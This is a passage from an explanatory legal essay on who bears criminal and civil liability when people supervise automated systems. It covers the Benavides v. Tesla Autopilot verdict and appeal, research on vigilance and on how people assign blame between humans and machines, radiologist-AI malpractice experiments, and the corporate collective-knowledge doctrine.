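A judge set Butler's bail at $150,000, and he was due in court on 6 July. The charge still appears to be pending, with no reported plea or trial. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, is also investigating the crash, according to *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash that killed a woman* (Chen, 2026).

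### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S home from his office in Boca Raton, Florida. He was on the phone to an airline when he dropped the phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign in Key Largo at about 62 mph in a 45 mph zone, crossed a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The collision killed her and severely injured him.

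McGee had Autopilot on, but he was also pressing the accelerator. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Tesla's instructions warned against using the system except on divided highways without stop signs or crossing traffic. It also reports that the car had recorded 23 "strikeouts" in McGee's three months of ownership, including one on the day of the crash. Each strikeout disabled Autopilot after he ignored warnings, but he could cancel it by putting the car into park and then back into drive.

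Benavides' family and Angulo sued both McGee and Tesla. McGee settled for an undisclosed sum, and Tesla went to trial in 2025. An earlier jury had cleared Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking. Benavides and Angulo, by contrast, were bystanders who had never agreed to rely on the car or accepted its warnings.

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation. She let the jury consider whether the car's design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. Under Florida law, a design can be defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. It can also be defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable danger and the product was unreasonably unsafe without it. The jury must judge the product by the technology available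 when the company made it.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have used geofencing, software that restricts Autopilot to suitable roads. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that only one of the more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019, a Cadillac, used geofencing. The Cadillac allowed hands-free driving, whereas Autopilot required hands on the wheel. Tesla also said that its system followed lane markings, not maps, and that restricting it to approved roads would have deprived drivers of its help elsewhere.

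The plaintiffs objected that the car monitored the driver only by sensing force on the steering wheel and could not tell where McGee was looking. One of their experts said a longer lockout after a strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla answered that only four models used cameras to watch the driver, and that McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds.

The plaintiffs also said the car should have braked. A data-gathering program called "shadow mode" had detected the parked Tahoe, but it could not operate the brakes. Tesla said that emergency braking in 2019 was meant for vehicles directly ahead in the same lane. A car that braked for objects beside the road, it argued, would often brake unnecessarily and risk being hit from behind. In its tests, Tesla found that none of the top-rated 2019 cars could have avoided the crash.

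The plaintiffs complained that the owner's manual was available only on the car's screen and that the alerts did too little to keep drivers attentive. McGee admitted that he had never read the manual. In the 75 seconds before impact, the car sounded one alert and showed four visual warnings, including one that cruise control would not brake while his foot was on the accelerator.

The override is a strong defence to the complaint about braking, since few drivers would expect a car to stop while they are pressing the accelerator. It is weaker against the complaints about geofencing and monitoring, which concern an earlier stage of the drive. If Tesla had blocked Autopilot on that road, or had locked McGee out of it for the rest of the day, he might not have felt free to search the floor for his phone. Tesla calls this speculation, and people in ordinary cars do reach for their phones too. But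 Tesla had told drivers not to use Autopilot on such roads, so it had evidently foreseen the danger.

### Marketing and missing data

The plaintiffs used Tesla's advertising to show what buyers expected. Bloom's pre-trial ruling cited Musk's claims that the cars had "superhuman sensors" and that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. It also cited a 2016 promotional video, later revealed to have been staged, with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. The plaintiffs argued that even the name Autopilot was misleading.

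Tesla could fairly say that Musk's statements had not misled McGee, who had never heard or read them and knew that the car would not stop at the sign by itself. But the consumer-expectations test concerns ordinary buyers, so evidence about marketing can be relevant even if it did not influence the driver who crashed. Tesla says the plaintiffs offered no proof that Musk's statements had shaped those buyers' expectations either.

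The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or destroying data from McGee's car and called three witnesses solely on that subject. According to Tesla's motion, Bloom had already found that the company did not act in bad faith and that the plaintiffs suffered no prejudice, and the plaintiffs' own experts agreed that the relevant data had survived. Bloom later ruled that the issue could not support punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects.

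Tesla says this turned the trial into one about a cover-up that never happened. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, told the press that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. Her comment gives some support to Tesla's claim about the trial's focus, but it is weak evidence of the jury's reasons because she was not on the jury.

### From $129 million to $243 million

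In August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. Hanson Bridgett, a law firm, reports that it valued the losses of Benavides' parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla's bill follows from those figures:

- Total compensatory damages: $59 million + $70 million = $129 million.
- Tesla's share: 33 percent of $129 million = $42.57 million, of which $19.47 million was for the parents and $23.1 million for Angulo.
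- Punitive damages: $200 million.
- Tesla's total: $242.57 million, usually rounded to $243 million.

McGee's 67 percent came to $86.43 million. The jury could assign him a share of the fault even though he had settled and was no longer a defendant. Florida generally makes each party pay only for its own share, so Tesla did not have to cover his. Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the verdict, according to Fortune (2025).

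Compensatory damages are meant to make up for a loss. Punitive damages are an extra sum meant to punish the defendant and deter others, although the money usually goes to the plaintiffs. To win them in Florida, plaintiffs must prove intentional misconduct or gross negligence by clear and convincing evidence, a standard between the ordinary civil one and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The state's Supreme Court has described the required fault in product cases as a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter". The jury was therefore deciding a question about Tesla close to a criminal one, but on a lower standard of proof and without a prosecutor.

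### The appeal

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. She refused in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, as Insurance Journal reports. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

Tesla mainly argues that McGee alone caused the crash. He admitted that he would have stopped if he had been watching the road, and Tesla says no car on sale in 2019 would have saved his victims. It also argues that a carmaker is not liable for the harm reckless drivers cause.

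Several outside groups have filed briefs in support. The fullest is the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the business federation filed in July with three other trade associations. Its best argument is that the plaintiffs' case gives carmakers a reason to leave out driver assistance. The plaintiffs said that this car needed geofencing, a camera on the driver and braking for roadside objects because it had Autopilot, but they did not claim that every car needs them. Tesla might therefore have reduced its liability by selling a car with no driver assistance, even though such features could save thousands of lives. The Chamber calls the result an "innovation tax" on companies that introduce safety technology.

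The Chamber also warns that a jury, with hindsight, might treat an older car as defective for lacking a feature that had only recently become normal. Three-point seat belts, for example, were a new invention in 1959 and a national requirement by 1968. The Chamber further argues that nobody needs to be warned not to speed past a stop sign while searching the floor, and that adding obvious warnings teaches people to ignore all of them.

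The argument about incentives is persuasive if Autopilot merely failed to remove a danger that every car presents. It is much weaker if Autopilot created a new danger by encouraging drivers to look away, because a company should expect to be held responsible for the risks its features create. McGee's 23 strikeouts could support either view, since they might mean that Autopilot had made him complacent or that he would have been careless in any car.

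The claim that no other car could have prevented the crash is also a stronger objection to some of the plaintiffs' theories than to others. It is a serious objection to the braking theory. It is weaker against the theories about geofencing and driver-facing cameras, because both were on the market, even if no single car combined everything the plaintiffs wanted. The failure-to-warn theory seems weak too, since a driver who had just ignored five warnings would probably have ignored a better one. These weaknesses could matter a great deal, because Tesla contends that it is entitled to a new trial if the evidence doesn't support every theory the jury might have relied on.

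Tesla separately challenges the punitive damages, citing *Tesla v. Banner* (2025). In that case, a Florida appeals court refused to let the family of another crash victim seek punitive damages over a 2018 Model 3, because Autopilot was "state-of-the-art", met industry standards and came with repeated warnings. Federal courts applying Florida law normally have to follow such rulings. Before the trial, Bloom distinguished *Banner*, saying that it appeared to lack evidence that Tesla knew of the dangers and could have fixed them. Tesla replies that the family in *Banner* had produced much the same evidence. It adds that because Bloom ruled out Musk's statements and the data dispute as grounds for punishment, the plaintiffs had little left that the *Banner* court had not already considered.

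Even if some punishment is allowed, its size is in dispute. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Bloom measured the award against the full $129 million, while Tesla and the Chamber say that only Tesla's own share counts. They also argue that the US Constitution limits the award to no more than that share. The possible outcomes differ widely:

| Approach to punitive damages | Most the jury could award | Tesla's total bill |
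|---|---|---|
| Three times the full $129 million | $387 million, so the $200 million stands | $242.57 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| No more than Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| None allowed | Nothing | $42.57 million |

The argument for counting only Tesla's share seems strong. The Chamber cites a 2023 tobacco case in which Florida's Supreme Court used the damages left after subtracting the victim's share of the fault. It also points out that under Bloom's approach, a company 1 percent responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensatory damages but could face $3 million in punitive damages.

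Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the Eleventh Circuit to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists the appeal as pending, and the court does not appear to have ruled.

### Why only the drivers faced charges

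The *Benavides* jury found McGee twice as responsible as Tesla but still ordered Tesla to pay damages. Prosecutors can also charge both a driver and a company over one death, so the law did not require them to charge only the drivers in the Aziz Riad and Butler cases.

There were practical reasons to sue Tesla rather than charge it. The *Benavides* plaintiffs could win compensation by proving a defect, without proving what anyone at Tesla knew. To convict the company of manslaughter in Texas, as in Arizona, prosecutors would generally have to prove that the board or a senior manager was at fault. Evidence of earlier crashes and federal warnings might help, but prosecutors would have to connect it to particular executives and to the specific death. A verdict that Tesla was grossly negligent in selling a 2019 Model S would not establish that its executives were reckless about the software in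 Butler's car seven years later.

As with Vasquez, the case against the driver was easier to build than the case against the company. Police arrested Butler 12 days after the crash, when they already had the pedal data. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* sued Tesla in 2021 and spent four years obtaining evidence and arguing over which parts a jury could hear.

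## Experiments on supervision and blame

Rafaela Vasquez, Kevin Aziz Riad and George McGee were each supposed to watch a car that usually drove well without their help. Negligence law compares them with a reasonable person in the same position, so their guilt depends partly on how well anyone can do that job. Researchers have used driving simulators to test how well people do it. They have also asked the public who is to blame when a person and a machine both fail, which gives some idea of how jurors might react.

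### Watching a machine that rarely fails

People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them as time passes, even when they try to concentrate. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* links failures of attention to railway and aviation accidents, missed threats at security checks and medical errors.

In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 45 people supervise a simulated car on a city commute. Each person completed five 25-minute drives, with a day or two between them. Before every drive, the experimenters reminded participants to monitor the car and the road. A camera system also warned them if they looked away for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in total within half a minute.

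For 22 of the participants, the car drove perfectly until late in the last drive. Then it approached a construction barrier without slowing down or giving any warning. Drivers had just under six seconds left to act when they passed the speed limit sign in front of the barrier. Nineteen of the 22 did nothing until they had passed the sign. Eight came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, including two who crashed.

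The other 23 participants had a less capable car, which prompted them to take over five times per drive. They reacted faster than the first group when the car failed without warning. Fifteen acted only after the sign, four came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and one of those four crashed. The two groups took part in separate studies several months apart, so other differences between them may have affected the results. Still, the comparison suggests that people supervise a machine less well if it has never failed before.

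A prosecutor could use the same experiment against the driver, since 42 of the 45 participants avoided the barrier and Nkusi and colleagues consider the failure controllable for an attentive driver. The results may also not carry over to other drivers on real roads, because most participants were young men and a crash in a simulator hurts nobody.

Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, report that earlier simulator studies found no major overall difference in how well people noticed hazards when driving and when supervising. In one 40-minute study, however, performance fell more steeply over time when the car was automated. In Lee and colleagues' own experiment, with 48 drivers, most people driving the car themselves reacted before a possible hazard, such as a pedestrian walking towards the road, became a real one. When supervising,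 they tended to react later, although the experimenters had told them that the car could not detect hazards.

Once a car asks for help, the driver also needs time to respond. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on this "takeover time", measured from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One earlier analysis it discusses put the average at 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Many drivers take much longer than average, and takeover time does not include the time they need to avoid a hazard after they begin to act.

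Uber's alert in Tempe came too late for anyone to respond. The four seconds of amber light in the hypothetical warehouse may not be enough either, because the monitor had to notice one light among twelve screens, while the drivers in these studies had only one machine to supervise. An employer that allows only the average reaction time should expect a substantial minority of attentive employees to respond too late.

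### Blame for human and machine errors

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments in which Americans read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. In the most relevant versions, either a person or a machine drove, and the other was supposed to step in if the driver made a mistake. Participants rated how much each was to blame, from 0 to 100.

When only the human or only the machine had made a mistake, participants mainly blamed the one that had. When both had, as in the Uber crash, participants blamed the human more, by about 17 points in the first experiment, which had 786 people. They also blamed the machine less when its supervisor was human. A machine that drove into the pedestrian received a blame score of 57 if a human was supervising it, but 68 if another machine was.

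Awad and Levine expected juries to be too lenient towards carmakers in such cases, and suggested that federal safety rules might be needed instead. Their data only weakly support that expectation. In the last experiment, a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people read realistic newspaper articles, and the gap shrank to 2.6 points. The machine, or the company behind it, still scored about 66. The *Benavides* jury also put most of the blame on the driver, but it was not lenient towards Tesla.

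Other researchers have found a much larger gap. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked 250 people about a car that suddenly needed its driver to take over. They estimated that participants held the manufacturer about 56 points less responsible than the driver. Participants understood that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but did not therefore blame the driver less or the manufacturer more.

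More recent work has had similar results. Participants in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) held a person more responsible for a bad outcome when the person's teammate was an AI than when it was another human. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a simulated drone while an AI system limited them to six, four, two or one possible responses. The number of options did not affect how responsible they considered the AI and its developer.

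However, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. It also cites research showing that jurors held companies to a higher standard of conduct than individuals.

Their own experiment examined how people assign fault when, as in real trials, a jury cannot assign any to an AI system. They asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in stories about generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping carried out with a cloned voice. At first, 36 percent of participants put some of the fault on the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked participants to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. Among the responses that had blamed the AI, between 27 and 73 percent moved some of that blame to the victim or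 the user, depending on how the researchers calculated it.

A victim's family could lose a lot of money if jurors shift blame from a robot to the victim. Suppose a juror in the warehouse case values the loss at $10 million and first assigns 30 percent of the fault to the robot, 60 percent to the companies and 10 percent to the worker. The family receives $9 million if the robot's share goes to the companies, but only $6 million if it goes to the worker, or nothing in a state that bars claims by people who were 40 percent at fault. How much blame a human supervisor would receive is less clear, because the users in the experiment gave an AI instructions and were not employees assigned to watch it.

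### Radiologists who missed what an AI had found

Radiologists increasingly check scans with the help of AI, and sometimes the two disagree. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how this affects lawsuits in a randomised experiment published in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two hypothetical cases, one about a missed brain bleed and the other about a missed abnormality in the chest that led to a death. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

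| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often it wrongly clears scans | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

In a fifth version, the AI found the bleed and participants learned about its error rate. Bernstein says that knowing AI makes mistakes gave people more sympathy for radiologists who contradicted it.

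There is some logic in giving the AI's answer so much weight, though it may seem unfair because the radiologist made the same mistake every time. If the AI found the bleed, the bleed was detectable, and the radiologist had received a specific warning. How much that warning should count depends on how often the AI raises false alarms, so the warehouse monitor's lawyer would want the jury to know how often the amber light comes on for no reason.

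The way a hospital organises the work also affects whether people blame the radiologist. In a follow-up experiment with 282 people, the AI always found the bleed and the radiologist always missed it. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (74.7 percent) sided with the patient if the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's answer. If the radiologist had also looked at it beforehand, 74 of 140 did (52.9 percent). A hospital that leaves no time for the first look may therefore increase its radiologists' risk of losing a lawsuit.

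Such verdicts could encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgement. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have reasons not to disagree with AI, because the disagreement can be used against them if they are wrong. When they defer to AI for this reason, patients can face unnecessary tests and anxiety.

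The pressure to agree with AI may be weaker when its advice is unusual. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 Americans to rate, from 1 to 7, how reasonable a doctor's choice of chemotherapy dose was after it had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, following it scored 5.45 and rejecting it scored 4.74. When the AI had recommended a non-standard dose, the scores were nearly equal, at 5.16 and 5.03. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had found the same pattern among 2,000 Americans in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

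### From an experiment to a trial

Participants in these experiments typically read a short scenario alone, without hearing witnesses or cross-examination or having to persuade other jurors. According to AJMC (2026), a medical publication, the follow-up study of radiologists cannot predict real outcomes. The study's percentages also describe individuals rather than juries. If three-quarters of people favour the patient, a jury of twelve will start with nine on the patient's side on average, but those nine still have to win over some or all of the others.

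Blame also differs from guilt. Someone might give Vasquez 90 points out of 100 and still doubt that her conduct was a gross deviation from reasonable care. None of these experiments asked participants to apply the criminal standard of proof.

A court would be unlikely to accept a survey about blame as evidence of what a defendant deserves, but lawyers can use such a survey to decide whether to settle. Research on supervision is more likely to reach the jury, because it concerns facts that the jury has to decide.

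The supervisor's lawyers could call an expert in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In US federal courts and many state courts, the judge first checks that the testimony is based on reliable methods and would help the jury. English courts exclude expert evidence on matters that jurors can judge from ordinary experience, so a prosecutor might object that everybody knows what losing concentration is like. The defence could reply that few jurors have spent whole shifts watching a machine that almost never fails.

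If the judge allows the testimony, the expert would explain the research and compare the experiments with the defendant's job, including the length of the shift, the number of machines, the warnings and the time left to act. The prosecution could call its own expert to argue that an attentive person would have coped. In American malpractice cases, juries choose between such rival experts, whereas German courts usually appoint an independent expert whose opinion is often decisive, as Tacconelli and colleagues explain.

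Evidence of what most people do cannot by itself show what is reasonable. Most drivers sometimes speed, but speeding can still be negligent. The evidence should matter more when the charge requires gross negligence. If a third of conscientious people would have missed the same signal, it is hard to argue that missing it was bad enough to be a crime.

The same research can help a prosecutor or a victim's family make a case against the employer. They would have to show that the company should have expected inattention when it designed the job. Experiments from 2026 cannot prove what Uber should have known in 2018, but older research can. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The company's own records, such as Uber's 18 cases of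 operators using their phones, may be even better evidence.

Accident statistics could add to this evidence, but they are hard to interpret. According to *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China*, distraction contributed to 28.7 percent of reported crashes involving cars with limited automation and 9.8 percent of those involving other vehicles. But speeding was also more common in the automated cars, so their drivers may have been more careless generally. Journalists may also be more likely to mention distraction when a car was partly driving itself.

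Such evidence also makes it harder for the employer to argue that the lapse broke the chain of causation. It is much weaker evidence of recklessness, because a journal article can be published without any executive having read it.

For some newer AI systems, the employer may have given the supervisor an impossible task. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that checking every action of an AI agent would defeat the purpose of using one, while checking only general patterns could miss harm until it is too late.

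After the evidence, the judge instructs the jury on the law. Tacconelli and colleagues asked participants whether the doctor's decision "could have been made by other reasonably careful medical practitioners" in similar circumstances. A judge could ask jurors the same question about a supervisor with the defendant's training, workload and warnings. The judge could also explain that the death alone does not prove negligence, and that the employer's failings do not automatically excuse the supervisor. In a civil case, it might help to tell jurors that the AI's failure can count against a company that was negligent in building or using it. Nguyen and colleagues told participants only that they could not blame the AI, and participants then placed much of the blame elsewhere. Awad and Levine suggest that careful instructions and expert witnesses can reduce bias, but they doubt these would remove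 it.

### Distraction by choice

Prosecutors can reasonably answer much of the research on attention by pointing out that picking up a phone is a decision. The vigilance decrement can explain why even an attentive person on a long shift might look at the road and fail to notice a pedestrian. It doesn't explain why Vasquez was streaming a television show, which an attentive person could easily have avoided.

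The public may not make this distinction without help. Some of the drivers in Beckers and colleagues' stories chose to look for a podcast or read the news, while others began thinking about dinner or a holiday. Participants blamed both groups about equally. A supervisor whose mind wandered would therefore have good reason to ask for a jury instruction explaining the difference.

Boredom can also make bad choices more likely. Nkusi and colleagues describe four-week trials on real roads in which drivers using automation became more likely to be distracted as the weeks passed. Their own participants had a tablet with a quiz and videos within reach, so choice may also have contributed to some of the late reactions at the barrier. A supervisor who chooses to watch videos is not excused just because the choice was predictable. But an employer that can predict it should do more than ban phones,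 for example by regularly checking the recordings from its cameras.

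## Adding up what a company's employees know

Under the doctrine of collective knowledge, a company knows the sum of what its employees separately know. Uber would therefore have known about both the limit on the test car's braking and the operators' phone use, even if no single employee knew about both. American courts have developed the doctrine mainly in cases about banks, transport firms and government contractors. They disagree about whether it can make a company guilty when every employee is innocent.

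Suppose the warehouse company designed its own robots, so the engineer, the manager and the monitor all work for it. The engineer knows the detector misses one crouching worker in 1,000, but thinks three monitors are watching the screens. The manager knows the company has cut the number of monitors from three to one, but thinks the detector almost never fails. The monitor, who joined after the cut, knows warehouse staff keep muting the alarms, but thinks the robots stop by themselves.

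Suppose robots approach crouching workers 20 times a day, so the detector fails about once every 50 days. Three monitors with working alarms might stop the robot 99 times out of 100, leaving one collision about every 14 years. One monitor with muted alarms might stop it half the time, leaving one every 100 days. Each employee could honestly believe that the warehouse was fairly safe. Only someone with all three facts could work out that a robot would probably hit somebody within months.

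### The Bank of New England

The leading American case is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), in which the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a bank's conviction on 31 felony counts of failing to report large cash withdrawals. Federal regulations required banks to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 within 15 days, and a bank committed a felony if it wilfully failed to do so as part of a larger pattern. Between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough made 31 such withdrawals at one branch. Each time, he handed a teller two to four cheques for less than $10,000 apiece and received more than $10,000 in a single bundle of cash. The bank filed no reports until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

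The two head tellers, Patricia Murphy and Carol Orlandella, knew how McDonough withdrew his money and about the duty to file reports. An auditor had discussed with them how to handle customers who made several transactions in a day. Simona Wong, a teller, testified that she had learned from Murphy that his withdrawals were reportable. Jayne Brady, a project coordinator, had sent a memo on multiple transactions to every branch manager and head teller. Employees found McDonough's visits odd, guessed he was a bookmaker, and suspected he was splitting up his cheques to avoid the reports.

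The trial judge told jurors that the bank knew whatever any employee had learned in the course of their work. She added that if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all".

She instructed the jurors separately on wilfulness. They could find that the bank had acted wilfully if one employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or if the bank had "consciously avoided learning" about the requirements and its failure to report resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference". On that point, she told them to consider how the bank had taught its staff the law, checked their compliance and responded to warnings.

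The bank complained on appeal that these instructions let jurors convict it merely for poor internal communication. Judge Bownes disagreed, writing that because large companies split their operations into small components, the instruction on collective knowledge was "not only proper but necessary". He also found enough evidence of wilfulness. According to Wong, Murphy had once decided not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". And since the staff were so suspicious of McDonough, jurors could treat their failure even to ask about his withdrawals as flagrant indifference.

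The jury acquitted McDonough and both head tellers, which left the bank as the only guilty party.

### Two readings of the case

On the narrow reading, the bank was guilty because it had deliberately or indifferently disregarded the law. Adding up what its employees knew established only that the bank knew the reporting rule, and prosecutors still had to prove wilfulness separately. On the broad reading, the employees' combined knowledge can itself count as the guilty mind. A company could then be guilty even if each employee knew only an innocent part of the facts and nobody was indifferent.

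*How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) gives an example in which the broad and narrow readings lead to different results. Employee A certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. Employee B knows about a conflict but not about the certificate. The company has made a false statement, but neither employee has lied. The broad reading makes the company guilty of lying anyway. Under the narrow reading, the company knew both facts but is innocent unless prosecutors can prove something more.

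Nyquist and her colleagues, who are defence lawyers, favour an especially narrow reading. They say the First Circuit seems in the end to have relied on Murphy's guilty mind, which would make the case an ordinary example of respondeat superior. That is hard to reconcile with Murphy's acquittal, and it leaves out the court's separate finding of flagrant indifference. The opinion is easier to understand as requiring either one employee who acted wilfully or an organisation that was flagrantly indifferent. Combining what several innocent employees each knew would not have been enough for a conviction, although some of Bownes's general remarks about corporate knowledge sound broader than that.

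The bank's case also may not have needed aggregation, because Murphy apparently knew both what McDonough was doing and that the bank had to report it. No one in the warehouse knows that much.

### Courts that refused to add up intent

Several later courts accepted that employees' knowledge can be added together but said that their intent cannot. A federal court in Pennsylvania made this distinction in a 1990 case about another bank, according to Nyquist and colleagues.

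The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected this approach most fully in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). The company was advising the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for recycling slightly radioactive material. It certified that it had no conflicts of interest while working for businesses involved in such recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act, a civil statute that makes contractors pay triple damages for knowingly false claims, and won a judgment of about $6.5 million.

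The trial judge had told jurors to combine what all the employees knew into "one collective pool of information". They could find that the company had acted knowingly if that pool gave a reasonably complete picture of the false claims. The D.C. Circuit threw out the verdict under the Act and ordered a new trial. Under the Act, "knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but not honest mistakes or ordinary negligence. Judge Tatel pointed out that the instruction allowed a verdict against the company even if no individual knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts.

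The government relied on *Bank of New England*. Tatel answered that wilfulness in that case had depended on particular employees, and that Congress had already dealt with companies that divide up their knowledge. If a contractor's structure kept it from learning that its claims were false, a plaintiff could use this to prove deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. Jurors could therefore consider the company's "systems and structure" as well as individual employees. Tatel thus refused to establish a company's knowledge by adding up facts that were innocent on their own, but he left room for finding the organisation itself reckless, at least under this civil statute.

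### A death at a nursing home

Massachusetts prosecutors tried to use aggregation in a homicide case, *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America, Inc.* (2010). The facts come from evidence the prosecutors presented to a grand jury, and the company did not concede those facts.

Julia McCauley, who had brain damage and dementia, lived in a Life Care nursing home in Acton. In 1999 staff found her in her wheelchair between the two sets of front doors. A doctor ordered her to wear a WanderGuard, a bracelet that sounds an alarm and briefly locks the doors when the wearer comes near. A nurse had to check the bracelet every night and tick a box on McCauley's treatment sheet. At least two employees knew she had since tried to leave several more times.

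In January 2004 the director of nursing asked an administrative employee to "clean up" the residents' treatment sheets. The employee misunderstood and deleted the WanderGuard orders. To catch such mistakes, two nurses were supposed to check every sheet independently at the start of each month. Two nurses checked McCauley's sheet in February, and neither noticed the missing order. One of them, nursing supervisor Gayle Edwards, did the only check in March, and nobody checked the sheet in April. Colleagues said they had discussed the deletions with Edwards, but she denied knowing about them when she checked the sheets.

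On the night of 16 April, McCauley's unit was short of staff. A substitute nurse who did not know her checked for a WanderGuard bracelet only when a resident's sheet listed one. Shortly before seven the next morning, an aide wheeled McCauley, who was 74, to the nurses' station near the entrance. She was not wearing the bracelet. A few minutes later she went out through the doors, fell down eight steps and suffered fatal injuries.

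Prosecutors obtained an indictment against Life Care for involuntary manslaughter and neglect of a resident, but charged no employee. They proposed to prove the charges by combining what several people knew and did. The state's highest court unanimously refused to allow this.

In Massachusetts, involuntary manslaughter requires wanton or reckless conduct, which means disregarding a high likelihood of serious harm. Gross negligence is not enough. Justice Cowin reasoned that if one nurse's ordinary negligence is not manslaughter, neither is the negligence of five. She called it "illogical" to turn several people's carelessness into a company's recklessness. A company is reckless only if at least one employee was reckless when they acted or failed to act.

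Cowin also thought that convicting a company when nobody in it was blameworthy enough to be guilty might violate due process. Life Care said that if convicted, it would lose its Medicare and Medicaid licences and therefore its entire nursing home business. Cowin distinguished *Bank of New England* as a case about a regulatory offence that required little more than knowledge.

That distinction is weaker than it looks, because the jurors in the bank's case had to find considerably more than knowledge. They had to find a specific intent to disobey the law, or at least flagrant indifference to it. Cowin's stronger point is that disregard for a reporting rule differs from disregard for a person's life.

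The claim that carelessness cannot add up is also open to objection, because the home's safeguards depended on one another. Skipping the April check would have mattered little if the order had still been on the sheet, and deleting the order would have mattered little if the monthly checks had worked. As with the three facts in the warehouse, the lapses were much more dangerous together than any of them was alone. Ordinary mistakes can therefore add up to an extreme risk, but recklessness requires that someone recognised the risk and ignored it, and the combined danger does not show that anyone did.

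Another objection is that some of the failings were hardly any one person's. Nobody checked the sheets in April, and the unit was short of staff. A court that looks for one reckless employee can easily miss a badly run organisation. WBUR's *Mass. High Court* (2010) reports that Martha Coakley, the state's attorney general, argued that a charge was appropriate because numerous employees had failed to protect McCauley. Ben Robbins of the New England Legal Foundation, which supported Life Care, replied that her theory would impose the consequences of a conviction "where nobody has committed a crime".

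Under the rule, a company's guilt can also depend on how it divides work. In *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006), the same court held a company guilty of motor vehicle homicide through the conduct of one driver reversing a truck. Life Care spread the task of protecting McCauley among at least half a dozen people, so it was less likely that any one of them had committed the whole crime.

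The case against Life Care could still continue after the ruling. A judge had already decided that the evidence against Edwards alone was enough for it to proceed under respondeat superior, and the high court left that decision in place.

The collective knowledge doctrine survived *Life Care* in Massachusetts. Goodwin's *Massachusetts Court Upholds Collective Knowledge and Veil Piercing* (2011) describes how the state's Appeals Court distinguished *Life Care* a year later. Nyquist and colleagues explain that the Appeals Court allows aggregation for crimes that require only knowledge, but not for crimes of intent or recklessness. In 2022 the court let prosecutors use the doctrine against a cleaning company accused of labour trafficking. English courts, like the court in *Life Care*, have refused to aggregate employees' faults in homicide cases, while a Canadian statute allows a form of aggregation.

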